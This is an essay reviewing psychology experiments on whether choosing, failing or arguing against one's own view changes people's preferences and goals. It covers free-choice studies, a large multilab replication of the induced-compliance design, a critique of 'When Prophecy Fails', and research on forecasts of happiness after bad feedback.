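Economists infer people's tastes from their choices, which is harder if choosing changes those tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested whether choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again, even when their first choice reveals nothing about their tastes. They call this the "mere choice effect". They set out their hypothesis and analysis in advance and recruited 840 people in Britain.

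In one part of the experiment, the target was a lottery that paid £3.60 with a probability of 56 per cent and £1.20 otherwise. Some participants first had to choose between the target and a slightly worse lottery, such as one with the same odds but a top prize of £3.40. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the target. Others had to choose between the target and a slightly better lottery, such as one with a top prize of £3.80, and so had good reason to reject the target. All participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that paid £3.20 with a probability of 62 per cent and £1.40 otherwise. The target is worth slightly more on average but the new lottery is safer, so the decision depends on a participant's taste for risk.

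Participants did this for eight targets, and the researchers paid each person according to one of the lotteries she had chosen. The main analysis covered the 586 people who always took the better lottery at the first stage. On average, those who had chosen the targets later preferred them to the new lotteries 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them did so 6.02 times. People in a separate group who had never seen the targets before picked them 6.06 times.

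In half of the comparisons, at least 86 per cent of people preferred the target, which left little room for an increase. In the other half, people who had earlier chosen the target picked it about 60 per cent of the time and people who had rejected it about 58 per cent, a difference that was also not reliable. The researchers aimed for 650 participants in the main analysis, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. They fell somewhat short, but would very probably have detected an effect of d = 0.40.

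This result conflicts with the meta-analysis less than it appears to. Someone who chooses a lottery with a top prize of £3.60 over one with a top prize of £3.40 at the same odds gives up nothing, so according to dissonance theory she has nothing to justify. Her reason for choosing is also obvious, so according to Bem's self-perception theory she doesn't need to infer that she especially likes that lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that their experiment does not test choices that involve a trade-off.

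But the lack of a trade-off cannot be the whole explanation, because Sharot's participants could not see what they were giving up and still changed their ratings. They did not know why they had picked one destination over another, so they could suppose that they had liked it. A holiday also has many features to dwell on or ignore, whereas a lottery has only two prizes and their odds, all of which the participants could see.

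Alós-Ferrer and Granic also point out that earlier studies mostly used ratings and hypothetical choices, while they used real choices with money at stake. This may matter, since a small change in liking is often too weak to change what someone picks. But the people in the experiment with faces changed their later choices, and the hungry volunteers who squeezed a handgrip to win snacks changed their ratings even though they were working for real food. The clear reason for each choice and the fixed nature of the lotteries seem more likely to explain the result. If so, people should find it easier to revise their liking for things that are open to interpretation, such as a holiday or a goal like "do very well in chemistry", than for lotteries.

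### Changes that happen while people decide

People may also change how much they like the options while they are still deciding, before there is any choice to justify. According to the value-refinement account, a person starts with only a rough idea of how much she likes each option. If the choice is close, she thinks harder about it and her estimates become more accurate. She might remember that she always gets tired of a certain chocolate bar halfway through. Some of this added accuracy carries over to her later ratings. On this account, her ratings change because she has learned something about her tastes, not because she needs to feel better about her choice.

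Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks, choose between them in 50 pairs, and rate them again. One group chose by clicking on a snack. A second group used sliders to rate both snacks in each pair before clicking on the one they preferred, and the ratings of the paired snacks had already spread by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale before the click. A third group used only the sliders, with the higher rating counting as the choice, and the spread was 6.5 points. By the final ratings, the spread had fallen to about 2 points in both slider groups, the same as in the group that only clicked.

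Chen and Risen's artifact probably doesn't explain these figures. It arises when researchers pair items that the participant herself rated alike, which selects for errors in her first ratings. Lee and Holyoak based their pairs on other people's ratings, so errors in a participant's first and last ratings should cancel out on average. They also found that people chose faster and more confidently when their ratings of the two items had moved further apart during the decision, and that the final ratings matched people's choices better than the first ones did.

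The participants may still have decided silently and then moved the sliders to match. Those who used only the sliders may have exaggerated the difference to make sure the computer recorded the right choice, which could be why their spread was larger. Lee and Holyoak accept the first possibility and say that the second can explain only part of their results. They also do not rule out further changes after the choice, which some of the other experiments suggest do occur. People who saw only nonsense letters had nothing to think over, and careful thought about two faces does not explain why people later preferred the one they had turned down.

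More than half of the spread that Lee and Holyoak measured during the decision had disappeared by the end of the session. They suggest that people exaggerate the difference between two options to settle on one, and then largely return to their earlier view. It is unclear how long the rest of the spread lasts. Sharot and her colleagues tested people again after three years but, as Izuma and Murayama point out, did not report a significant difference then between items people had chosen before the second rating and items they chose after it.

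### Infants and the role of self-image

Some versions of dissonance theory, such as Aronson's and Steele's, explain these changes by a person's wish to think well of herself. Babies are useful for testing this explanation because they have little or no developed idea of themselves. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020) reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. The babies chose between two toys, and then between the toy they had not picked and a new one. According to Medical Xpress (2020), they reliably chose the new toy, but the effect disappeared when the researchers decided which toy they would play with first.

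That comparison does not rule out Chen and Risen's explanation, because when the researchers choose the toy, they remove the baby's act of choosing but also lose the information about which toy the baby liked less. The researchers still concluded from the whole series that the babies' preferences had really changed, and that neither the appeal of novelty nor existing preferences explained the results.

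A later preregistered experiment by Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022), *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, used blind choices and found a higher starting age. It tested 200 children aged 16 to 36 months. Those aged 26 months and over preferred a neutral toy to one they had unknowingly rejected, and preferred one they had unknowingly chosen to the neutral toy. Younger children showed no such pattern, and the data were evidence against an effect at that age. Because a blind choice reveals nothing about a child's tastes, this is the cleaner test, and it casts some doubt on the claim about babies.

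Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues had expected the effect to appear as children developed a self-concept, but found no link between the effect and their measures of self-concept in the second year of life. They suggest that some part of the self-concept that develops later may still matter. Even so, neither set of experiments gives much support to the idea that people change their liking after a choice mainly to protect their self-image. An adult who fails at something she cares about may well change how much she likes it for that reason, but the free-choice design offers little evidence on whether she does.

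### From liking to goals

In nearly all of these experiments, people could have had the thing they ended up liking less. A study by Sonja Lyubomirsky and Lee Ross, described by Izuma and Murayama, is a closer match to sour grapes. High school seniors rated the colleges they had applied to, then rated them again after learning which had accepted them. The students, especially the happier ones, lowered their ratings of the colleges that had rejected them. Chen and Risen's artifact does not affect this finding, because the colleges' decisions were not evidence of the students' tastes.

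Even these students changed only how much they liked a college. Participants in the free-choice experiments did not have to say what they were trying to achieve and had no chance to change what counted as achieving it. The chemistry student has spent a year on her goal and failed to reach it, whereas Lee and Holyoak's participants said which of two pictured snacks they preferred and then raised their rating of one relative to the other by about two points out of 100.

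## Experiments on arguing against one's own view

In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers lead people to argue or act against their own attitude and then measure whether that attitude has changed. The free-choice experiments suggest that people come to like what they pick slightly more, but they don't measure whether people come to believe what they say. That question matters for the chemistry student, who may tell her friends that marks are unimportant only to save face.

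Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1959. They gave people a dull task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Afterwards, those paid $1 were more likely to say they had found the task interesting, while those paid $20 did not change their opinion.

On Festinger's account, a person paid $20 has a good reason to lie, while a person paid $1 has almost none. The person paid $1 can't take back the lie, but she can decide that the task was not so dull. The result surprised psychologists who expected larger rewards to change attitudes more. Bem's self-perception theory also fits the result.

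### From payment to free choice

The effect of money could be explained in other ways, so in the 1960s researchers began to vary people's freedom to refuse instead. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to write. Students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitude more. Researchers still use this design, and some have tried it on the language model GPT-4o.

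Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a typical version in 1983 with 30 people who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour of it because they were told to, and ten freely wrote against it. The first group's attitudes changed more than those of the other two. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) used the published statistics to calculate an effect of d = 2.40. If attitude changes followed a bell curve, the average person's attitude in the first group would have changed more than the attitudes of about 99 per cent of the people in the others. A typical effect in social psychology is about 0.43.

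An estimate from so few people is very imprecise and likely to be too high. With two groups of ten, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if d is at least 0.94. If journals mostly publish significant results, nearly all published effects from such studies will be large, even if the real effect is small or absent.

Most of the evidence comes from small studies. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) collected 104 studies that used the essay task and varied people's freedom to refuse. Apart from their own, these averaged about 17 people per group, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.43. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance.

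### A replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on Croyle and Cooper's experiment. They recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and experts approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. In 37 of the laboratories, students gave their views on several university policies at least a week before the experiment, so the researchers could measure how much each person's views changed.

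In the laboratory, each student read on a computer that the university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used harder exams or 6 a.m. classes instead.) Some students were asked to write only arguments for the increase, which a committee would supposedly use to decide. The rest were asked to suggest other policies for future committees to look into, which served as a neutral essay.

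The students then called the experimenter over. Students in the low-choice group all had to argue for the increase, and the experimenter simply told them to begin. In the two high-choice groups, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing to go on and gave them a consent form to sign. The experimenter did not know which of the two essays these students had to write. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the policy from 1 to 9.

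Vaidis and colleagues excluded people who had guessed the study's purpose, would not be students at the same university the next year, or had been interrupted. That left 3,822 people for the main comparison, more than twice as many as needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects of 0.20 to 0.25.

| Average rating | Argued for the policy, high choice | Argued for the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
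|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflict while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the high-choice group felt much freer to refuse than those in the low-choice group, but they supported the policy no more strongly afterwards. The difference in support was d = −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Two earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect at 0.81 and 0.51, and the interval's upper limit is less than a tenth of the smaller estimate. Several of the laboratories had found the effect in the past, but the results did not differ reliably between laboratories.

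Arguing for the policy changed students' views slightly. Those who freely argued for it supported it more than those who freely wrote a neutral essay (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34), but at 2.6 out of 9, most were still firmly opposed. The neutral group's support had also risen by about half a point since the earlier survey, perhaps because they had read that the university was considering the policy. So only about half of the one-point rise among students who argued for the policy seems to come from writing the essay.

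Earlier researchers usually left out people who refused to write or who argued for their own side, which may explain part of the effect they found. Suppose ten students rate a policy 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, for an average of 2.5. If the two strongest opponents refuse and the researcher drops them, the average rises to about 2.9, although nobody has changed their mind. This is more likely to happen when students have just been told they may refuse.

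In the replication, 11 per cent of the high-choice group asked to argue for the policy refused or did not follow the instructions, compared with 6 per cent of the low-choice group. Vaidis and colleagues kept these participants in their main analysis. When they left them out, the effect of choice was still only 0.015. Following a rule they had set in advance, they excluded one laboratory, in Oman, because 40 of its 76 eligible participants refused to write the essay.

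Vaidis and colleagues did not vary payment, so their experiment did not directly test the 1959 result. But it removes much of the support for the general idea behind that result, that people change their attitudes more when they have less excuse for what they did.

### Why arguing changed people's views

In Festinger's original theory, dissonance required only conflict, not free choice, and some recent versions return to this view. This would explain why both groups that argued for the policy came to support it more and reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group.

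But if discomfort caused the change, students who felt more discomfort should have changed more. In the high-choice group that argued for the policy, students who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted supported the policy less. Vaidis and colleagues also compared this group with the neutral group after adjusting for discomfort. If discomfort explained the essay's effect, the gap between the groups should have shrunk, but it grew slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51 points. Adjusting for conflict raised it to 0.63.

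These analyses are inconclusive because students rated the policy before they reported how they had felt while writing. Students who had already come to accept the policy may have remembered less discomfort, roughly as dissonance theory would predict. Strong opponents may also have felt worse about the essay and been less likely to change their minds.

Another explanation is self-persuasion. Students who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some convincing, even if they feel no discomfort. Having a choice about writing the essay should then make little difference, as Vaidis and colleagues found. People also persuade themselves more when the arguments come easily, so students who struggled with the essay might have felt more conflicted and changed their views less. The neutral group wrote about other policies, so they had no reason to think of arguments for higher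 fees.

Bem's self-perception theory fits less well. Vaidis and colleagues point out that it does not involve discomfort, although people could feel uncomfortable without the discomfort changing their views. A bigger problem is that the low-choice group changed their views as much as the high-choice group, even though the experimenter's instructions gave them an obvious explanation for writing the essay.

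Self-persuasion seems the simplest explanation of the whole pattern, but this experiment cannot separate it from the effect of inconsistency. Another experiment could do so by asking people with no opinion on fees to write the same essay. They would not be contradicting themselves, so any change in their views would have to come from the arguments.

If the self-persuasion account is right, the chemistry student could talk herself into a new aim without needing to relieve discomfort. She tells her friends that employers ignore marks and that understanding lasts longer, and comes to half believe it. Her wish to avoid feeling like a failure may still matter, because it leads her to look only for reasons that support the new aim.

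### Whether the low-choice group felt free

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice group did not feel very constrained. Its average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free to refuse, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why they changed as much as the others.

Sleegers and colleagues checked this against 61 studies that had reported how free people felt. In most of them, the low-choice group felt less free than the low-choice group in the replication. But in nine studies it felt freer, and the researchers who ran those studies still interpreted their results as supporting dissonance theory.

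The objection also depends on how freedom affects dissonance. If dissonance increases steadily with freedom, a difference of two points on a nine-point scale should have produced some difference in attitudes. If dissonance appears only above some threshold of freedom, both groups may have been above that threshold. Dissonance theorists have suggested both relationships but have not agreed on either, and without a stated threshold it is hard to know what result would count against the theory.

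In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling instead of by assigned group. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who felt free to refuse moved towards it. Pauer and colleagues suggest that freedom matters after all, but that telling people they may refuse is no longer a good way to vary it, because people now sign consent forms that stress their freedom and are used to "choosing" things such as browser cookies.

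Sleegers and colleagues replied that people who feel freer may differ in other ways. Students with strong views on fees may have felt less free while arguing for an increase and been less likely to change their minds. In the neutral group, students who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain. The students also reported how free they had felt after rating the policy, so some may have felt freer in hindsight because they had come to agree with what they wrote. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids these problems, and that comparison showed no effect of choice.

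The Harmon-Joneses raised other possible problems, including the length of the essays, a short unrelated task beforehand, and COVID-19 safety measures that might have given students another explanation for their discomfort. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, the essay should not have changed their views either. They added that the effect must be rare in everyday life if a short task beforehand can remove it, because people are nearly always in the middle of something.

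Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of dissonance theory's experiments and do not claim to have disproved the theory. The corrected free-choice studies still show an effect of choosing. But anyone who cites induced compliance as proof that people change their attitudes to justify free actions now has to weigh a large, preregistered study against many small ones.

### The prophecy of 1954

A famous case that dissonance theorists cite from outside the laboratory looks more like the reinterpretation of a goal than anything in the essay experiments. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The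 three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, committed members who had one another's support kept their faith, and the group, which had avoided publicity, began to seek converts. Festinger and his colleagues argued that winning converts helped members reassure themselves that they had been right.

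Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, disputes nearly every part of this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He used Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which include the researchers' notes from their time with the group. The papers became available in early 2025, according to Bunk, a history website.

The notes and other records show that the group was seeking converts before the prophecy failed. In the spring of 1954, Martin wrote down messages telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her main followers, sent her prediction to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The book says that none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

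Kelly also compares two visits that the book treats differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, Martin spent an hour and a half doing the same with an air force sergeant, and the book uses this to show how hard the group was working to win converts.

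Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker. By 18 December the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected, so Festinger and his colleagues could explain recruiting from that day on as a response to disappointment. The letters, magazine articles and messages from earlier in the year are harder for them to explain.

The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to be observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. One paid observer made up a dream about being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation of her prophecy. On the night the saucers were due, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation for why none had come, then went outside. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help, made a speech about having given up too much to doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his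 own doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened, started writing, and then revealed the message that the flood had been called off.

Without Riecken, Martin might have produced a similar message or the group might have broken up that night. There is no way to tell, so the message is poor evidence of what believers do when left to themselves.

The group soon dissolved. Martin gained new followers later in life, but Kelly found that 24 volumes of Martin's teachings contained no defence of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it. The psychologists' own accounts are also inconsistent. The 1956 book describes only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, as heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that the group had 25 to 30 members who believed completely.

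Kelly concludes that the psychologists deliberately misled their readers. Their notes show that they knew about recruiting that they played down or left out of the book, though it is harder to establish what they believed while writing it. A commenter on *debunking when prophecy fails*, a LessWrong forum discussion, joked that Kelly's story supports the theory, because the psychologists responded to a failed prediction by promoting it more widely. But if they knew that the prediction had failed, as Kelly argues, they were deceiving other people rather than themselves.

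Kelly also cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which support the book's claim that a failed prophecy leads to more recruiting. Some scholars of religion have held that such groups at least tend to survive. Kelly replies that groups that fall apart are harder to find and study, so the known cases make survival look more common than it is.

Kelly accepts that members acted for several days as if the new message were true, so the case still shows a brief reinterpretation. Two later remarks that he treats as retreats from the prophecy could also be reinterpretations of it. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same editor, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Both had given up the original prediction, but Laughead suggested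 that something like it had come true.

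## Experiments on failure and goals out of reach

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to fail or succeed, then compare how much the two groups want what they were trying to get. They could not make that comparison for the night of 21 December 1954, because everyone waiting for the saucers saw the prediction fail.

### Two opposite predictions

Theories of scarcity predict that people value something more when it becomes harder to get. Sellers rely on this when they let customers believe a product is about to run out. In *Why do we give up so easily?*, Folkestad interviewed Hallgeir Sjåstad, a researcher at the Norwegian School of Economics, about people who miss the exam grade, job or running time they wanted. The scarcity models Sjåstad described predict that these people will want the missed goal more than before.

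Reactance theory leads to the same prediction for a different reason. Jack Brehm, who ran the first free-choice experiment, proposed in 1966 that people want something more when they feel someone is taking away their freedom to do or have it, because they want the freedom back. The four-year-olds in Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment behaved roughly like this when the experimenter took a toy away or forbade it with a severe threat.

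The sour-grapes prediction is that people who fail will value the goal less. Both predictions could be right, but about different obstacles. A student who fails a test learns something unpleasant about herself, unlike a child who loses a toy to a strict adult, and the more the student still wants a top mark, the more the failure is likely to hurt.

### Forecasts of happiness after a bad score

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) tested the two predictions against each other in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, which Pedersen (2020) summarizes in a news item with the same title. The researchers ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, randomly assigning participants to receive good or bad feedback. The feedback concerned a practice round of a cognitive test in five of the experiments and academic performance in the other.

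In Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers describe telling half of the participants that they had scored in the bottom 20 per cent and the other half that they had scored in the top 20 per cent, regardless of their real scores. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how good it would feel to reach the top 10 per cent on the actual test. Later the researchers gave people a top score on that test and asked how they felt.

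People with a bad practice score predicted that a top score would make them less happy than people with a good practice score predicted. When they received a top score, the two groups were equally happy, and those who had started badly were much happier than they had predicted. The effect appeared in laboratory, field and online settings, and two of the experiments were preregistered replications. In the last and largest test, people who had failed also predicted less pride and gratitude.

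People generally overestimate how strongly a future event will affect them, a tendency psychologists call the impact bias, but these participants underestimated the effect.

If failing had made them care less about a top score, they should have enjoyed it less when they got one. They enjoyed it as much as everyone else, so failing seems to have distorted their forecast without much changing what they wanted. Sjåstad and colleagues think the low forecast protects people's self-image. Scientific American reports that participants with bad scores also denied that the test had much to do with who they were or how well they would do in life. They stopped denying it once they had a top score.

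That reversal is one of the signs of motivated change, but it may not show, as the researchers think it does, that the participants knew all along that the test mattered. A person who has just reached the top 10 per cent has a motive to think the test important, just as she had a motive to dismiss it an hour earlier, so her second opinion may be no more honest than her first.

Surprise could also explain the equal happiness at the end. A top score is a bigger surprise to someone who expected to do badly, and pleasant surprises feel good. If failing lowered the value of a top score from 8 to 7, and the surprise of getting one added a point, the final ratings would match even though the participants did care less. The defensive account is simpler because it does not need two effects that happen to cancel out, but happiness ratings alone cannot exclude the surprise explanation. An experiment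 could help by letting people choose, before they hear of any success, how hard to work for a second attempt.

The hungry volunteers in the handgrip experiment did face a choice of that kind, and failing to win a snack seems to have made them want it slightly less. But Vinckier and colleagues did not let them taste the snacks during the task, so the volunteers may have misjudged how much they would enjoy the ones they missed.

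### Defence or low expectations

Low expectations might produce the low forecasts without any need for self-protection. *Should We Really Be Afraid of "Weakness"?*, a paper on what happens when people hear their shortcomings described as weaknesses, interprets such experiments this way. Bad feedback lowers people's expectations, and people value an outcome less when they do not expect to get it. Someone who thinks a top score is very unlikely may not imagine it in enough detail to find it exciting.

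One way to test this idea is to ask people to predict how somebody else would feel. *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people expected somebody who went from a poor result to an excellent one to be happier than somebody who did well throughout. An onlooker can see that the first person's chances looked poor, so low expectations do not automatically produce a low forecast of happiness. The forecast seems to fall only when the failure is one's own, which favours the defensive account.

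People with a strong drive to achieve are harder for both sides to explain. They were the main exception in the experiments by Sjåstad and colleagues, because after a bad score they correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. If low forecasts protect people's self-image, those who care most about doing well should have the most to protect and should lower their forecasts the most. One answer is that ambitious people see a bad practice score as a problem they can fix, so a top score still seems possible and they have nothing to defend against. But that answer makes expectations a large part of the explanation.

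The evidence for self-protection is also indirect. Sjåstad and colleagues base it on a mediation analysis, a statistical check of whether one measured response accounts for the link between two others. People who dismissed the test as irrelevant tended to predict little happiness, but the researchers assigned only the feedback at random. Under Bem's self-perception theory, the order could be reversed, with someone first predicting little happiness and then concluding from that prediction that the test must not matter to her.

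### Wanting what is likely to happen

Other experiments change people's expectations without making them fail at anything. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) asked whether people like an outcome more as it becomes more likely, even if they have no control over it and would not have chosen it.

Psychologists already knew that people's hopes and expectations go together. One study of the 1980 American presidential election found a correlation of 0.51 between expecting a candidate to win and preferring him. But a correlation cannot show whether preferences influence expectations or the reverse, so Kay and colleagues manipulated people's expectations.

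In the week before the November 2000 election, researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a prediction of the result, attributed to a group of experts with an excellent record. The survey had five versions, with predictions ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

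Republicans rated both Bush and Gore more highly the more likely each seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush higher as his chances rose, though the trend for Bush fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). People who supported neither party showed no reliable trend. Kay and colleagues conclude that only people with something at stake adjust their wishes, though they acknowledge that partisans may differ from other voters in other ways.

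A Democrat who hears the experts forecast an easy win for Bush also learns that many voters like him, and may take that as a point in Bush's favour. This would be learning or conformity, not an attempt to prepare for defeat.

The second experiment avoided this problem. Each of 203 Stanford students was told that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of either an increase or a decrease in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either small or very large, and the students rated how desirable it would be on a 15-point scale. They rated a large decrease as less desirable when it was unlikely (sour grapes) and a large increase as less undesirable when it was likely (a sweet lemon). The likelihood of a small change made no difference to how desirable students rated it.

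The adjustment made an unwelcome outcome easier to accept, but students still preferred lower fees to higher ones, whatever the odds.

The students may also have learned something from the odds. The notice attributed them to national trends and Stanford's economic situation, so a student who read that a large increase was 80 per cent likely could have concluded that the university needed the money and objected less to the increase. This might also explain why only large changes had an effect, because few people would look for a justification for a small one.

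Even so, both experiments suggest that unlikely outcomes can lose some of their appeal when nobody has failed at anything, so self-protection after a failure cannot be the only cause of sour grapes. Low expectations alone do not seem to be enough to cause it either, since they had no effect on people who cared little about the outcome. A 1982 study by Tom Pyszczynski, which Kay and colleagues describe, found a similar pattern. People who thought they had a good chance of winning a lottery found the prize more attractive than people who thought they had a poor chance, but only if the prize was large.

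Pyszczynski thought that people belittle a prize they are unlikely to win to spare themselves disappointment. Setting a lower goal does not always prevent disappointment. In an experiment from *On Averting Negative Emotion*, people chose a target financial return between 0 and 20 per cent. Among those who reached their target, people with low targets were more disappointed than people with high ones, with averages of 5.42 and 3.14. The difference disappeared when the experimenters reminded people of their target while giving them the result. Without the reminder, people may have forgotten how low their target was and compared the result with what they might have had. But people chose their own targets, so the cautious people who set low ones may be more easily disappointed in general.

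### Outcomes that are settled and outcomes that can change

Some researchers have also compared people's attitudes just before and just after an outcome became real. Kay and colleagues describe surveys in which Ronald Reagan became more popular with voters immediately after he won the 1980 election, and Jimmy Carter became less popular after he lost it. In a study of the 1994 race for governor of Texas, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found that Democrats rated Bush more favourably after his victory than before it, and adapted to the defeat better than they had expected.

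These changes cannot come from a person's own failure. But as Kay and colleagues point out, the surveys do not control for what happened in between. A new president receives flattering coverage and makes a gracious speech, and the loser's party starts to blame the loser. Voters may have responded to these events rather than to the result.

Kay and colleagues also cite Gilbert's work with Jane Ebert on changeable outcomes to support the idea that people adjust their wishes to outcomes they cannot reverse. If this is right, people should adjust less when they can still change their minds. In *Reversible decisions* (2013), Bullens, van Harreveld and colleagues report that while a decision is still open, the rejected option looks better and the chosen one looks worse.

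Something similar may apply to losing. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were sure they had lost a game were gloomier about both what was coming and what had already happened than people who thought they still had a fair chance.

Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment seems to contradict this, since the children liked the missing toy more even though they could do nothing about the experimenter's decision. But the experimenter had only taken the toy out of the room, and a four-year-old may well have expected to see it again.

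### When a setback sours a goal and when it sweetens one

Hou and colleagues tested whether the meaning of a failure determines its effect. They asked people recruited online to estimate weights and quantities in pictures, such as the weight of a whale or the number of leaves. In their larger experiment, which had 407 participants, some people read that these were "fun tests". Others read that the test measured intelligence and ability, and that high scorers were more likely to achieve success and well-being. They then told people at random that they had scored in the top 15 per cent, near the middle or in the bottom 15 per cent, and asked how happy a later score in the top 10 per cent would make them.

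| Average forecast of happiness, out of 10 | Told top 15 per cent | Told bottom 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| "Fun" tests | 8.45 | 8.65 |
| Test of intelligence and ability | 9.50 | 8.42 |

When the test supposedly measured ability, people with bad scores predicted about one point less happiness than people with good scores, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. When it was supposedly for fun, the scores made no reliable difference. Hou and colleagues treat the 0.2-point gap in the first row as evidence that harmless failures make success seem more appealing, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

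People who failed made much the same forecast whichever description they had read. The people who stood out had just heard that they were highly intelligent and looked forward to hearing it again. So success may have raised people's forecasts more than failure lowered them. Hou and colleagues did not measure how people felt after a later success, so their data cannot show which forecasts were wrong. In the experiments by Sjåstad and colleagues, the forecasts of people who had failed were wrong, which is better evidence that failure itself lowers the forecast.

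Mood may account for part of the effect. In the ability condition, people with worse scores also reported lower mood and self-esteem, which together accounted statistically for about 40 per cent of the link between score and forecast. People in a low mood may expect less pleasure from almost anything, so a low forecast need not be a defence against this failure. Researchers could check this by also asking participants how much they would enjoy something unrelated to the test, such as a holiday.

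Hou and colleagues found better evidence of sweetening in a smaller experiment with 168 people. They introduced it as a fun quiz and gave each person a good score on one estimation test and a bad score on another. People tended to predict that a later top score would make them happier if it was on the test they had done badly on. They also thought a high score on that test would be harder to get, rating the difficulty at 8.74 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.28 for the other test. Lower expectations therefore went with predictions of greater happiness, the opposite of what the expectation account predicts. But everyone also received a good score, which may have made the bad one easier to bear.

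Steele's version of dissonance theory would predict this, since other sources of self-worth should reduce the need to belittle the goal. Research on envy gives some further support. Kristofferson, Lamberton and Dahl (2018), in *Can Brands Squeeze Wine from Sour Grapes?*, found that consumers with low self-esteem withdrew from a brand when they felt hostile envy, whereas those with higher self-esteem liked it as much as before or more. This fits poorly with the idea that confident people feel the most dissonance when they fall short. A mark of 62 conflicts more with a confident chemistry student's view of herself, but she may also feel less need to explain it away.

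The evidence that working harder for a reward makes people like it more is weaker than people often suppose. In some laboratory studies, people preferred shapes they associated with hard work for a reward to shapes they associated with easy work for the same reward. But when Vinckier and colleagues looked only at the snacks that volunteers had won, they found that squeezing the handgrip harder had no reliable effect on how much volunteers liked the snack afterwards.

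The chemistry student's exam has most of the features that seem to make people devalue a goal. She cares about the mark, it supposedly measures her ability, and 62 is her final result unless the university lets her try again. The offer of a second exam puts a better mark back within reach, which should make it more attractive again. But she has to decide whether to take the exam before she knows how a better mark would feel. If she declines because she thinks an 80 would hardly please her, she loses the chance to find out whether she is wrong.

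## Experiments on changing what counts as success

Sjåstad and colleagues gave people a bad practice score and defined a top score as the best 10 per cent. Participants could still decide that a top score would hardly please them, but the definition prevented them from deciding that they already had one. Most goals outside a laboratory are vaguer and leave more room for reinterpretation.

### Traits that people define for themselves

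Most people think they are better than average at most things they value. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors said they did above-average work. They argue that people reach such views largely by defining success in ways that suit them.

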